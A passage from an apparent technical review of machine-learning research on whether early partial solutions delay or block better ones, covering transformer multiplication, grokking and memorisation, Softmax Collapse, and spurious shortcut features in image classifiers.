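where aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers. The last digit of this total goes into the product and the rest carries over. For 12 × 34, the totals are 8, then 1×4 + 2×3 = 10, then 1×3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408. The carry into a middle column therefore depends on all the columns to its right.

Bai and colleagues taught a network of the same size to do this without writing out its working. At first, each training example included the full working. With every pass through the data, they removed eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and answer were left. After 13 passes, the network got every test product right. The ordinary network failed on the same 80,800 problems without the working, even with 12 layers instead of 2.

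The successful network's first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the sequence. Its second layer then collected the results it needed for each digit of the answer. When Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time, this network's output changed in the right places. In the ordinary network, some input digits that should have affected the middle of the product did not.

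Removing the working gradually gives the network extra help and leaves the easy digits in place. So does adding the running-total target, which brought the same small network to 99%. Neither experiment therefore tests whether learning the easy digits blocks the network from learning a better algorithm.

There is also some evidence that the outer digits did not interfere with learning the middle ones. As in the moving-window-sum task, the loss scores each output separately. Once the ordinary network had learned the easy digits, almost all of the remaining gradient came from the middle digits, yet their loss stayed flat. Gradient starvation would have left the middle digits with little gradient. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) also found that transformers learned the digits of an answer "semi-independently", though in the simpler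 task of multiplying a long number by a single digit.

### Changing the layout of the problem

In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (October 2026) give the strongest evidence that the easy digits aren't the obstacle. They trained a six-layer transformer on a million products of four-digit numbers, with no intermediate steps and no extra training target. The model got 1% of the products right when the digits were written together and 89% with a space between every two digits. Two more runs with the spaces got 80% and 78%.

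The outer digits were just as available with the spaces as without them, and the network still learned them first. It then learned the others from the outside in, ending with the two in the middle. Without the spaces it never learned the middle digits, even in twice as many training steps. So the same early partial solution preceded both success and failure.

A transformer predicts each token at the position just before it. Without spaces, the position that holds one digit of the answer must also be used to compute the next digit. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that a space helps because its position is used only to compute the next digit. They found that the network's internal activity at the space depended on the carry into the next column. When they copied this activity from one problem to another, one of the middle output digits changed to match the copied carry in up to 84% of cases.

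The experiment doesn't show that the free position is what matters, because the spaces also give the network more positions to compute with and may help it line up the columns. Only one network was trained without spaces, so the gap could be somewhat smaller than it looks. But Bai and colleagues had already seen ordinary training fail on the compact format, with a different network and the digits in the opposite order.

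*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* goes further and attributes the difficulty of learning multiplication entirely to a mismatch between how the digits are laid out and the type of network. It places the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid. At each step, values move diagonally towards the first column, where carries pass from one row to the next, so every operation involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of two to six binary digits. By applying the rule repeatedly, it then multiplied numbers of 4,096 binary digits without error in tests.

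This result shows that multiplication doesn't require links between distant digits, but it is weaker as an explanation of why transformers fail. Unlike Bai and colleagues' ordinary network, the small network was trained on the correct result of every step. It could also take as many steps as it needed. Two kinds of transformer and a Mamba model, given the same grid and training, learned to predict single steps perfectly but failed when they had to repeat those steps on longer numbers. Changing the layout was therefore not enough by itself. The comparison with and without spaces is cleaner because it changes only the format, though adding spaces also leaves some errors.

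Large language models also have trouble with multiplication, but their limit is higher. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models get more than 90% of three-digit products right without writing out any reasoning, but even the frontier models tested cannot do five-digit products this way. The limit applies only to answers without written reasoning. The small transformer of Satariyan and colleagues reached 100% in 13,000 training steps when it could write out its intermediate steps.

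None of these multiplication experiments removed the outer digits, so none shows that learning them blocks learning the middle digits. An experimenter could test this by supplying the outer digits in the question and checking whether the model learns the middle ones sooner. For now, it is more likely that the middle digits are hard to learn in the usual format, whether or not the model also has to learn the outer ones.

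### A sorting network that skipped the steps

A network trained on every intermediate step of an algorithm can still learn a different way to reach the answer. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) examined a standard network for learning algorithms on insertion sort, which takes the numbers in a list one at a time and moves each one left past any larger numbers. The network trains on the final order and on "hints" that describe the list after each step.

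During 1,000 training steps, the loss on the final order fell quickly while the loss on the hints hardly changed. Mylonas and Spyropoulos then read out the network's answer after each step of its computation. For lists of 16 numbers, 32 of the 64 test lists were fully sorted at step 4. Real insertion sort needed 14 or 15 steps on each of those lists.

The network probably had a quicker method than insertion sort. It could pass information between every pair of numbers, so in principle it could place each number by counting how many others were smaller. Mylonas and Spyropoulos didn't identify the method. Reading out an answer early uses part of the network in a way that training never did, so the low accuracy on the hints is more direct evidence that the network wasn't following insertion sort. Ordinary gradient starvation can't explain the failure to learn the hints, because they had their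 own loss, which stayed high. Training was short, so the network might have learned the hints with more of it.

They then designed a network to make shortcuts much harder. Each position in the list could exchange information directly only with its neighbours, apart from one shared signal. Between steps, each position could store only its number and one of six roles, such as "the number now being moved". After training on lists of 16 numbers, this network correctly sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers.

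However, it succeeded only with an extra training target that indicated whether the current number had reached its place. Without that target it sorted no lists, even of length 16, although it was trained on the correct roles and values at every step. The shared signal contained the information it needed, but the network didn't learn to extract it. So removing the quick route was not enough to teach insertion sort, just as removing the later nodes was not enough to teach path finding. The sorting experiments don't meet the definition of blocking either, because the successful network also had a new architecture, built-in comparisons between neighbours and more supervision.

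## Memorisation as the early solution: evidence from grokking

The easy rules for path-finding and multiplication also work, within their limits, on new problems. Memorisation, by contrast, is a partial solution that gets every training example right but doesn't help with new ones. In grokking, a network memorises its training data first and learns the general rule later, sometimes much later, so it is a natural place to look at whether an early solution delays or blocks a better one.

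### The two curves

The standard task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, 60 + 50 comes to 13. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, trained a one-layer transformer on half of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the other half. In nine of ten runs, accuracy on the training pairs passed 99% at step 800. Accuracy on the test pairs didn't pass 99% until step 1,840 on average.

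By then the network has a method that works for any pair of numbers. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues describe networks that place the numbers around a circle, with number t at the angle 2πkt/97 for some whole number k. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and any total over a full turn wraps around automatically.

As with other early solutions, the fact that memorising comes first doesn't show that it held the rule back, and the gap between the training and test accuracy curves can be misleading. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on modular division. In the smallest models that learned the task, the two curves rose together, but these models didn't learn the rule any sooner than larger ones. By Song and Ye's fitted formula, doubling the number of weights cuts the time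 to generalise by slightly more than half. Larger models have a gap because their memorising speeds up even more.

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, attribute the delay before generalisation to a search for the few directions that the network's embeddings need to use. For modular addition and similar tasks, they can calculate these directions before training. When they supplied them at the start, the delay disappeared. Gopalani and Hu similarly ended the plateau in their moving-sum task by supplying trained embeddings and attention weights. Neither result rules out that the early solution slows the search, and testing that requires changing how the network memorises.

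### Two circuits under weight decay

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer an explanation of why a network would ever leave a memorised solution. A circuit, in their loose usage, is an internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits, the scores from which the network computes its probabilities. Both a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit can fit the training data, and the network adds up their logits. Training minimises

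cross-entropy + (α/2)‖θ‖²

where cross-entropy is the many-class version of the logistic loss, ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights (their norm), and α sets the strength of weight decay.

Once the network gets every training answer right, larger logits still lower the cross-entropy, but they require larger weights, which increase the weight penalty in the loss. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. If the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one, the network can reduce its total loss by strengthening the former and weakening the latter. Truong and colleagues measured a squared weight norm of about 3,900 when their networks had memorised the data and about 300 after they had generalised.

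Weight decay also limits gradient starvation, because it keeps the memorising circuit from growing too confident.

Varma and colleagues tested their reasoning in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one for each circuit, whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. When the generalising table was more efficient but slower to learn, test loss fell late, as in grokking. When it was less efficient, its strength never grew. When the network learned both tables equally fast, test loss fell without the delay.

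Varma and colleagues' account of grokking assumes that the generalising circuit is slow to learn, but leaves the reason open. It explains why memorisation is temporary, but doesn't require memorisation to slow the learning of the generalising circuit.

### How much data makes memorising too costly

A memorising circuit must store more information for almost every new training example, while a generalising circuit already handles new examples. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that memorising would become less efficient as the dataset grew, but generalising would not.

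They tested this on addition modulo 113. They gave every training pair a random label to get networks that could only memorise. To get networks that relied on the rule, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks in which the trigonometric method accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, but the generalising networks didn't. Efficiency also varied a lot between random seeds.

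There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Weight decay favours the rule above that size and memorising below it, so a network that has already learned the rule should lose it if training continues on a small enough dataset. Varma and colleagues called this "ungrokking". To test for it, they trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they generalised, then continued training on a small subset. If the subset was small enough, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to near zero. The change from high to low accuracy was sharp and occurred at almost the same dataset size whatever the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. Several other tasks gave similar results.

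Ungrokking is better evidence than a failure to generalise from scratch that memorisation can block the rule. A network that hasn't generalised might just need more time, because the wait grows faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks. Networks that ungrok had already learned the rule and then lost it. Below the critical dataset size, memorising does better on the training objective, so more training of the same kind leads away from the rule. Park and colleagues' Markov-chain networks also lost a general algorithm they had already learned, but their training data hadn't changed.

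Varma and colleagues thought a network trained on a dataset near the critical size might end up with a mixture of the two circuits, which their theory allows but does not require. They trained 200 networks on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six finished with partial generalisation, including one that reached 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully, and Varma and colleagues guess that many of the partial cases would have done the same if trained for longer.

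They acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why networks sometimes grok without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits, though more weakly than weight decay does, which would also explain why grokking is slower in those cases.

### Features that change late

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, produced grokking in a small network trained with plain gradient descent, squared error and no weight decay. The task was again modular addition, with 23 numbers and 90% of the pairs used for training. The weight norm rose during training, so a network can generalise without a falling norm.

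Their explanation concerns how much a network changes its features, the internal quantities that it computes from the input. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the features stay nearly fixed, and the network behaves like a linear model:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀)

where w₀ is the starting weights. If those random features suit the task badly, the network can still fit a small training set with them, but it does poorly on new inputs. In rich training, the features themselves adapt to the task. Grokking happens when a network fits the data lazily and its features change only later.

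Kumar and colleagues worked this out for a network with N hidden units,

f(x) = (α/N) Σ φ(wᵢ·x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²

and the target ½(β·x)², which depends on a single direction β. Here α scales the output. If α is large, a tiny change in the weights is enough to fit the data, so the features barely move. The other setting, ε, controls how well the starting features suit a quadratic target. With D inputs, a lazy network needs about D²/(2ε) examples to generalise, or 10,000 for D = 100 and ε = 0.5. A network that adapts its features needs a number closer to D. Grokking is possible in between.

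Early in training, test error rose because the network was fitting the quadratic target partly with a linear function. It fell once the weights began to line up with β. The delay before this drop grew when α was raised and disappeared when α was lowered. Lowering α also removed grokking from handwritten-digit recognition, without changing the size of the starting weights, and from a transformer trained on modular addition with cross-entropy and an adaptive optimiser.

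On this account, memorisation and the delay in learning the rule both occur because changes to the weights hardly alter the features. The early fit could still lengthen the delay by leaving too little gradient to learn new features. Another result from the same work suggests that a good early solution can make the final one worse. Networks whose starting features suited the task better generalised almost at once but finished with higher test error than networks that had to learn new features.

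The two accounts are compatible. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) proves that with weak weight decay, training first moves quickly to the lazy solution, then drifts slowly through solutions that fit the data towards one with smaller weights. Weight decay would then speed up a change that can happen without it. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of the weight norm as unresolved.

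### When rounding error stops learning

Without weight decay, many networks memorise and never generalise. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traced some of these failures to numerical errors in the computer's arithmetic.

A network turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing each exponential by the total. A standard 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, so adding anything smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves it at exactly 1. Once the correct logit leads the others by about 16, their exponentials are too small to change the total. The computed probability is then exactly 1, and both the loss and the gradient for the correct answer are exactly 0. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse. With 64-bit numbers, the lead has to reach about 36.

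They trained a network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. When they used 40% of the pairs for training, test accuracy stayed at chance. With more pairs, it rose until the collapse set in, which happened sooner with 32-bit numbers than with 64-bit ones. Some gradient for the wrong answers survives the collapse, but when the researchers set only the gradient for the correct answer to zero, generalisation stopped in much the same way.

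Then they replaced the exponential with a function that grows slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 for x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) for x < 0

For logits of 8 and −8, the exponentials differ by a factor of almost nine million, while the values of s differ by a factor of 81. With this function, called StableMax, the network that had been stuck at chance generalised, still without weight decay and while its weights grew. The network could therefore represent the rule, but the collapse had prevented it from learning the rule.

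StableMax removes a consequence of memorising, but the network still memorises first. Another experiment by Prieto and colleagues comes closer to removing the memorised solution itself. Networks usually receive each number as a list of 113 digits with a single 1, which makes individual pairs easy to distinguish. In this experiment, each number was instead given a random code of 14 binary digits. Training and test accuracy then rose together, without weight decay. The random codes contain no information about the order of the numbers, so they probably helped by making memorising harder. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that memorising can block the better algorithm rather than only delay it, at least without weight decay and at ordinary numerical precision. Part of the gradient is zero in this case, whereas in gradient starvation it only becomes very small.

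Why do the logits grow so large? Once every training answer is right, a network can lower its loss just by multiplying all its logits by the same factor, which changes none of its answers. In many networks, making the weights larger without changing their direction does exactly this. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorisation the updates lined up closely with this direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer. They designed an optimiser that removes that part of the gradient g:

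g − (θ·g / θ·θ) θ

A transformer trained with it on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no early phase of pure memorisation. They argue that weight decay works more slowly because, at first, increasing the logits lowers the loss by more than it raises the penalty.

This is stronger evidence than the gap between the curves that the early solution causes a delay, because the intervention changed when the network generalised. It suggests that the delay comes from the network growing more confident in answers it already gets right. The optimiser also slows the growth of the weights, so each step can change their direction more, which may account for some of the speedup.

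Rounding error also complicates older reports of grokking without weight decay. Some of those runs showed sudden spikes in the loss, which researchers thought might cause generalisation. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) found that the spikes vanish when only the loss is computed with 64-bit numbers. Prieto and colleagues think such spikes may rescue a network from full collapse.

### What sets the length of the wait

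Truong and colleagues propose a formula for networks trained with weight decay. If each step shrinks the squared norm by a fraction γ, the wait is roughly

(1/γ) · ln(squared norm after memorising / squared norm after generalising)

In their standard runs γ was about 0.0014, so doubling the ratio of the norms would add about 500 steps. The formula predicted a wait of 1,251 steps, and the measured average was 1,000. They ran 293 networks in all, including a test of eight strengths of weight decay:

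| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Average step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,700 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – |

The failures at the top of the table probably reflect delay rather than blocking, since those runs lasted only 15,000 steps. If the time to generalise keeps growing in inverse proportion to weight decay, a network with weight decay of 0.01 would need around 120,000 steps. Very strong weight decay keeps the network from building up the large weights that memorising needs and, if it is strong enough, from fitting the data at all.

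The formula is less accurate when the task changes. As the modulus rose from 53 to 127, the predicted delay before generalisation fell by 40% and the measured delay by 72%. Modular multiplication took longer than addition, as expected from the larger weights of the networks that memorised it. On a parity task, all 15 networks had generalised by the time they memorised the training data, and their weights grew afterwards.

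Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted a different law to 384 configurations of a simpler network. Increasing weight decay tenfold made generalisation about 4.4 times faster, compared with six times faster in the table when weight decay rose from 0.1 to 1. The amount of data had the largest effect. Doubling it made generalisation about four times faster, while doubling the network's width made it only about 1.2 times faster.

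Song and Ye asked at what model size grokking first appears. For each model they measured how long it took to learn modular division and how long it took to memorise random labels containing the same amount of information. They expected grokking to begin at the size where memorising becomes faster. Across ten prime moduli, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although grokking typically began in models about a third smaller than predicted. Their fitted curves stop crossing at a modulus of about 168, so above that no model of any size should grok consistently. They found five exceptions between 173 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. These measurements can be used to predict when memorising will come first, but Song and Ye say they didn't measure whether the two processes interfere.

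Some theories explain the delay before generalisation as the time a network takes to escape a solution it is stuck on. *A Stochastic–Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) models the memorising solutions as a shell around a compact core of generalising ones, and calculates how long noisy training takes to move a network from the shell to the core. But Jeong and colleagues intervened during training and found that noise didn't determine the length of the delay on any of their tasks. A delay can also occur without a memorised solution. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a late, sudden drop in test error in a linear network that couldn't memorise its noisy data. Before the drop, the network was stuck on a solution that captured only one of two patterns.

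### Datasets that speed up fitting and slow down the rule

More data doesn't always make the rule quicker to learn. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained transformers to fill in a table that scores how well two five-letter strings match. Each entry follows from three of its neighbours by a fixed rule, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole table was right. They varied the training set from 200 to 100,000 examples and counted the training steps needed to reach a given accuracy.

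Around the dataset size where networks first began to generalise, adding examples made them fit the training set sooner, although there was more of it to fit. Beyond a certain intermediate size, adding examples made them generalise later when measured in training steps, but sooner when measured in passes through the data. The two measures differ because, at 160 examples per step, 50,000 steps cover a set of 1,000 examples 8,000 times and a set of 100,000 only 80 times.

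To see how much of the fitting was memorising, So and colleagues added four random binary digits to the end of each answer. No rule predicts these digits, so a network can only memorise them. On small datasets, the networks learned the tables and the random digits at a similar pace. On larger ones, they learned the tables first, though the tables were much longer. As test accuracy began to rise, it roughly matched the difference between training accuracy on the tables and on the random digits. The faster "memorisation" therefore seems to come from learning part of the rule, which then helps the network fit the training set. This reverses the usual picture of grokking, since the network learns the rule while it still has much of the memorising to do.

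Results on a simpler task suggest why small datasets can help networks learn the rule. In a row of 20 cells, each cell turns on if exactly one of its two neighbours was on. If cells are on or off at random, knowing one neighbour doesn't help predict the result, so there is no easy first step. But in a row with 14 cells on, a cell whose left neighbour is on will then be off about 68% of the time. When So and colleagues trained on rows with 13 to 15 cells on, networks given large datasets learned the rule in far fewer training steps, even when tested on random rows. Small random datasets contain weaker patterns of the same kind by chance. When the researchers balanced a dataset of 2,000 rows to remove some of these patterns, networks took longer on average to fit it.

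These accidental patterns help a network learn, as the lower terms do in Abbe and colleagues' staircases. The patterns don't hold in the wider population of rows, but a network that learns them finds the relevant inputs sooner.

A network can also generalise without giving up what it memorised. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Leon (2026) describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2023) in which some training labels were wrong. The network memorised all the labels early, when its test accuracy was near chance. Its test accuracy later became nearly optimal, while the wrong labels remained memorised.

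### Signs of the rule before test accuracy rises

Test accuracy stays low for part of the wait because the memorising circuit masks what the generalising circuit has learned. On a new pair, the generalising circuit supports the right answer, but the memorising circuit can support a wrong one. If the memorising circuit adds 5 to the wrong answer's logit and the generalising circuit adds 4 to the right answer's, the network's output is wrong even though it has learned much of the rule. Test accuracy jumps when the generalising circuit's contribution becomes the larger one. Varma and colleagues cite work by Nanda and colleagues (2023) in which the trigonometric method grew smoothly during the wait. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) finds the same masking in a simple statistical model, where the remaining effects of fitting irrelevant inputs can keep test accuracy low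 after the model has almost learned the right feature.

Truong and colleagues measured how much of their networks' output came from the frequencies that the finished solution would use. The share was already about 88% before test accuracy rose, and above 99% afterwards. Someone who knew those frequencies could have predicted that the networks would learn the rule. But the researchers identified the frequencies from networks that had already generalised, so this method does not help with an unfamiliar task.

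Ding and colleagues studied an earlier stage of training, when possible circles for modular addition, each with its own frequency, compete. A network starts with weak, random traces of every frequency and ends up using only a few. The frequencies that were strongest at the start, and those that grew fastest in the first steps, were more likely to survive, though neither measure fully determined which ones did. Networks with larger embeddings kept more frequencies. All of these circles support the same rule, so the result is about which version of the rule a network learns, and is little evidence about whether it will learn the rule instead of memorising.

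The shape of the loss may give a more general warning of grokking. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that curvature rose sharply 600 to 1,600 steps before networks generalised on modular arithmetic, in directions other than the main ones the weights were moving along. Suppressing movement in those directions prevented grokking, but artificially increasing the curvature didn't make it happen sooner.

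### Small tasks and repeated data

Grokking needs a dataset small enough to memorise and many passes through it. If every example is new, the network cannot lower its error by memorising, so training and test error fall together.

Grokking is also rare outside tasks like modular arithmetic. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that researchers have had to greatly enlarge the initial weights to produce it on other kinds of data, although Prieto and colleagues cite reports of similar transitions in vision and language. Varma and colleagues expect a language model to contain many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, that vary widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. Test accuracy would then improve gradually, with no sudden switch from one solution to another.

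These small tasks are useful because researchers know the rule, can recognise it inside the network, and can make memorising harder or easier without changing the rule. The results probably carry over best to models trained for many passes on a small dataset. Researchers cannot tell from such a model's perfect training score whether it has learned the rule, will learn it with more training, or has stopped learning.

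## Shortcut features in classifiers: unlearned, late or learned but unused

A perfect training score is also hard to interpret when a classifier has access to a shortcut feature. For example, a network that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds can do well by checking whether the background is land or water. If it fails on a duck in a forest, it may never have learned what ducks look like, it may have needed more training to learn this, or it may have learned it but given the background more weight. Researchers can separate these cases by building the shortcut themselves and controlling how often it predicts the correct label.

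### Shortcuts that are always right

Shah and colleagues made 50,000 training images, each with a handwritten digit placed above a photograph. One class paired zeros with automobiles and the other paired ones with trucks, so either the digit or the photograph was enough to identify the class. After training several standard image networks, they shuffled either the digits or the photographs among the test images to see which the networks relied on. Shuffling lowers a network's accuracy only if the network uses the part that was shuffled.

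They measured this with the randomised AUC, which describes how well the network's scores still rank one class above the other after the shuffle. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 when the scores carry no information about the class. In their synthetic data, each example is a list of 50 numbers. The first number is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one threshold separates them. Each of the other numbers also identifies the class, but the classes alternate across five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds. The randomised AUC was 0.5 when they shuffled the first number and 1.0 when they shuffled all the other 49. A network with 2,000 hidden units made no use of the other numbers even when there were 249 of them. Similarly, shuffling the photographs hardly changed the image networks' scores, but shuffling the digits scrambled them.

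When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks learned the complex ones from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy. On the photographs alone, one of the image networks reached 95.4% accuracy. The complex features were therefore learnable, but the simple one kept the networks' outputs from depending on them. Weight decay, dropout, adversarial training and averaging several networks did not change this dependence on the simple feature.

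Gradient starvation is worst when the shortcut is perfect, because the network has no exceptions to learn from. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for a linear shortcut that competes with a core feature. The core feature is whether exactly one of two inputs is on, which no single threshold can capture. When the shortcut's correlation with the label is as strong as possible, the shortcut always dominates.

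The randomised AUC depends only on the output, so it can't rule out masking. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested for masking by replacing the last layer. In a typical classifier, the earlier layers compute features, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of them. Last-layer retraining freezes the earlier layers, discards the last one, and fits a new one on a small set of examples where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. If the new classifier does well, the earlier layers had already learned the core feature, and the old last layer had given it too little weight.

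Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on stacked images, where the shortcut was a zero or a one in the top half. The core feature, in the bottom half, was either a digit (seven or nine), a piece of clothing (coat or dress) or a vehicle (car or truck). When the shortcut always matched the label in training, accuracy was 0% on at least one group of images whose halves disagreed. Retraining the last layer made accuracy high for the digits and the clothes, so the network had learned those features without using them. Accuracy recovered much less for the vehicles, the pairing closest to Shah and colleagues' images. A perfect shortcut can therefore leave a moderately harder core feature learned but unused, and it seems to prevent a network from properly learning a much harder one. When the shortcut was right 99% or 95% of the time, retraining the last layer recovered all three core features almost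 as well as training without the shortcut.

### Shortcuts with exceptions

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, measured how much an imperfect shortcut delays learning of the core feature. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. The core feature depends on one group of entries and always equals the label. The shortcut depends on a separate group and equals the label with probability λ, so it carries no information about the label at λ = 0.5 and predicts it perfectly at λ = 1.

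Each feature was either a parity (the product of all the entries in its group) or the sign of a staircase like those of Abbe and colleagues. Both kinds get harder to learn as the group gets larger. In a typical experiment, the shortcut was a parity of four entries and the core feature was a parity of ten.

The network had 100 hidden units and was trained on fresh examples at every step, so it could not memorise. Qiu and colleagues tested it on data where the shortcut was useless. They counted how many epochs of 10,000 examples it took for the network's answers to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature, which corresponds to 97.5% accuracy.

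The shortcut delayed learning of the core feature, and simpler or more reliable shortcuts caused longer delays. Learning slowed substantially even when the shortcut was nearly as complex as the core feature. The delay stayed small until λ reached about 0.8 and then rose steeply. Even at λ = 0.99, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

This experiment removes the shortcut unusually cleanly, because only the link between the shortcut and the label is missing at λ = 0.5. The inputs still contain the shortcut's entries, and each group of entries, taken alone, has the same distribution as at λ = 0.99. By contrast, the Markov-chain experiment of Edelman and colleagues also made the data more regular.

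Part of the delay follows from a short calculation. Suppose λ = 0.9 and the network has learned only the shortcut. Its best strategy is to give the shortcut's answer a probability of 90%. Its error is then 0.1 on the 90% of examples where the shortcut is right, and 0.9 on the other 10%. The average is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

compared with 0.5 for a network that has learned nothing. The gradient towards the core feature is therefore 36% of what it would be without the shortcut. For any λ the fraction is 4λ(1 − λ).

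The slowdown eases as the network learns the core feature, because the best contribution from the shortcut falls from ln(λ/(1 − λ)) to half that. The fraction then approaches 2√(λ(1 − λ)), the same expression as in Nagarajan and colleagues' linear example.

| λ | Core gradient when only the shortcut is learned | Core gradient when the core feature is well learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 96% | 98% |
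| 0.8 | 64% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 36% | 60% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 4% | 20% |

(Each percentage compares the gradient with that of a network at the same stage without the shortcut.)

These fractions fall smoothly, so they don't fully explain the sudden rise in the delay near 0.8. Qiu and colleagues suggest two further causes: the shortcut gets the stronger gradient at the start only if λ is high enough, and the neurons that have learned the shortcut are harder to change at high λ.

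Those neurons mostly kept responding to the shortcut, while the core feature developed in neurons that had not responded strongly to the shortcut early in training. Under simplifying assumptions, Qiu and colleagues prove that a neuron gets no gradient towards the core entries if each of its weights on the shortcut's entries is larger than all its weights on the core entries combined. In a small network, the shortcut could therefore take up neurons needed to learn the core feature. Qiu and colleagues also found a similar division in image networks. In one trained on birds, 135 features in the last layer mattered for recognising the bird and 72 for the background, and only six mattered for both.

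At high λ, the network also kept the shortcut after learning the core feature, even with weight decay, but at λ of about 0.6 the shortcut faded. This fits the calculation above, in which the shortcut's best contribution never falls below 1.1 at λ = 0.9 but drops to 0.2 at λ = 0.6.

### When the examples run out

An imperfect shortcut interferes more with learning the core feature when the dataset is fixed. On parity tasks with 20,000 examples, many of the networks Qiu and colleagues trained ended with a low correlation with the core feature.

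Shah and colleagues found something close to blocking with a shortcut that was right only 95% of the time. The simple number was uninformative for a tenth of the examples, while each complex number always identified the class. The networks ignored the complex numbers and reached 98% to almost 100% accuracy on the training data but only about 95% on new data. To score above 95% in training, they must have memorised many of the exceptions. The linear model of Puli and colleagues also memorised its exceptions. Networks trained without the simple number learned the complex ones and got every test example right.

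A 95% shortcut blocked the better features on a fixed dataset, while a 99% shortcut only delayed them when training continually supplied new examples. The tasks differ in other ways, but memorisation is a likely reason for the different results.

Qiu and colleagues also designed two tasks where the shortcut is nearly as hard as the core feature. In the first, the shortcut is a ten-term staircase and the core feature is a fourteen-term staircase, with λ = 0.9 and 60,000 examples. In the second, each image stacks two photographs. The core feature is whether one shows a cat or a dog, and the shortcut is whether the other shows a truck or an automobile, with λ = 0.95. The table gives the correlation between the network's answers and the core feature.

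| Task | Trained without a useful shortcut | Trained with the shortcut | Last layer then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircases | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Photographs | 0.70 | 0.375 | 0.55 |

Retraining the last layer closes about 30% of the gap for the staircases and about half of it for the photographs. That part of the gap was due to masking, meaning that the networks had learned core features that their last layer did not fully use. The remaining gap suggests that the shortcut also left the networks with poorer core features.

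These tasks are also a counterexample to an assumption behind a popular family of remedies. Methods such as Just Train Twice train a first network briefly, assume that the examples it gets wrong are the exceptions to the shortcut, and then train a second network more heavily on those examples. This requires a stage when the first network has learned the shortcut but not the core feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that shortcuts are learned faster early in training, but for a simplified model in which the two kinds of feature are separate.

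The parities had such a stage, but on the staircases the network learned both features side by side because both start with easy terms. Qiu and colleagues compared the list of suspected exceptions with the list of true ones by dividing the number of examples on both lists by the number on either. This score stayed below 0.5 on both hard tasks, no matter when they stopped the first network. The remedies then made matters worse. On the staircases, the correlation with the core feature fell from 0.56 to at most 0.28.

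### How much the last layer hides

Masking can be much larger in networks that start with good features. Kirichenko and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used Waterbirds, a standard benchmark of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95% of its roughly 4,800 training images.

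They also trained a network on images where the background always matched the bird. It scored only 38.4% on its worst combination of bird and background, but 94% on the worse of the two bird types when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%. The first network could therefore recognise the birds almost as well, but a misleading background overrode what it had learned.

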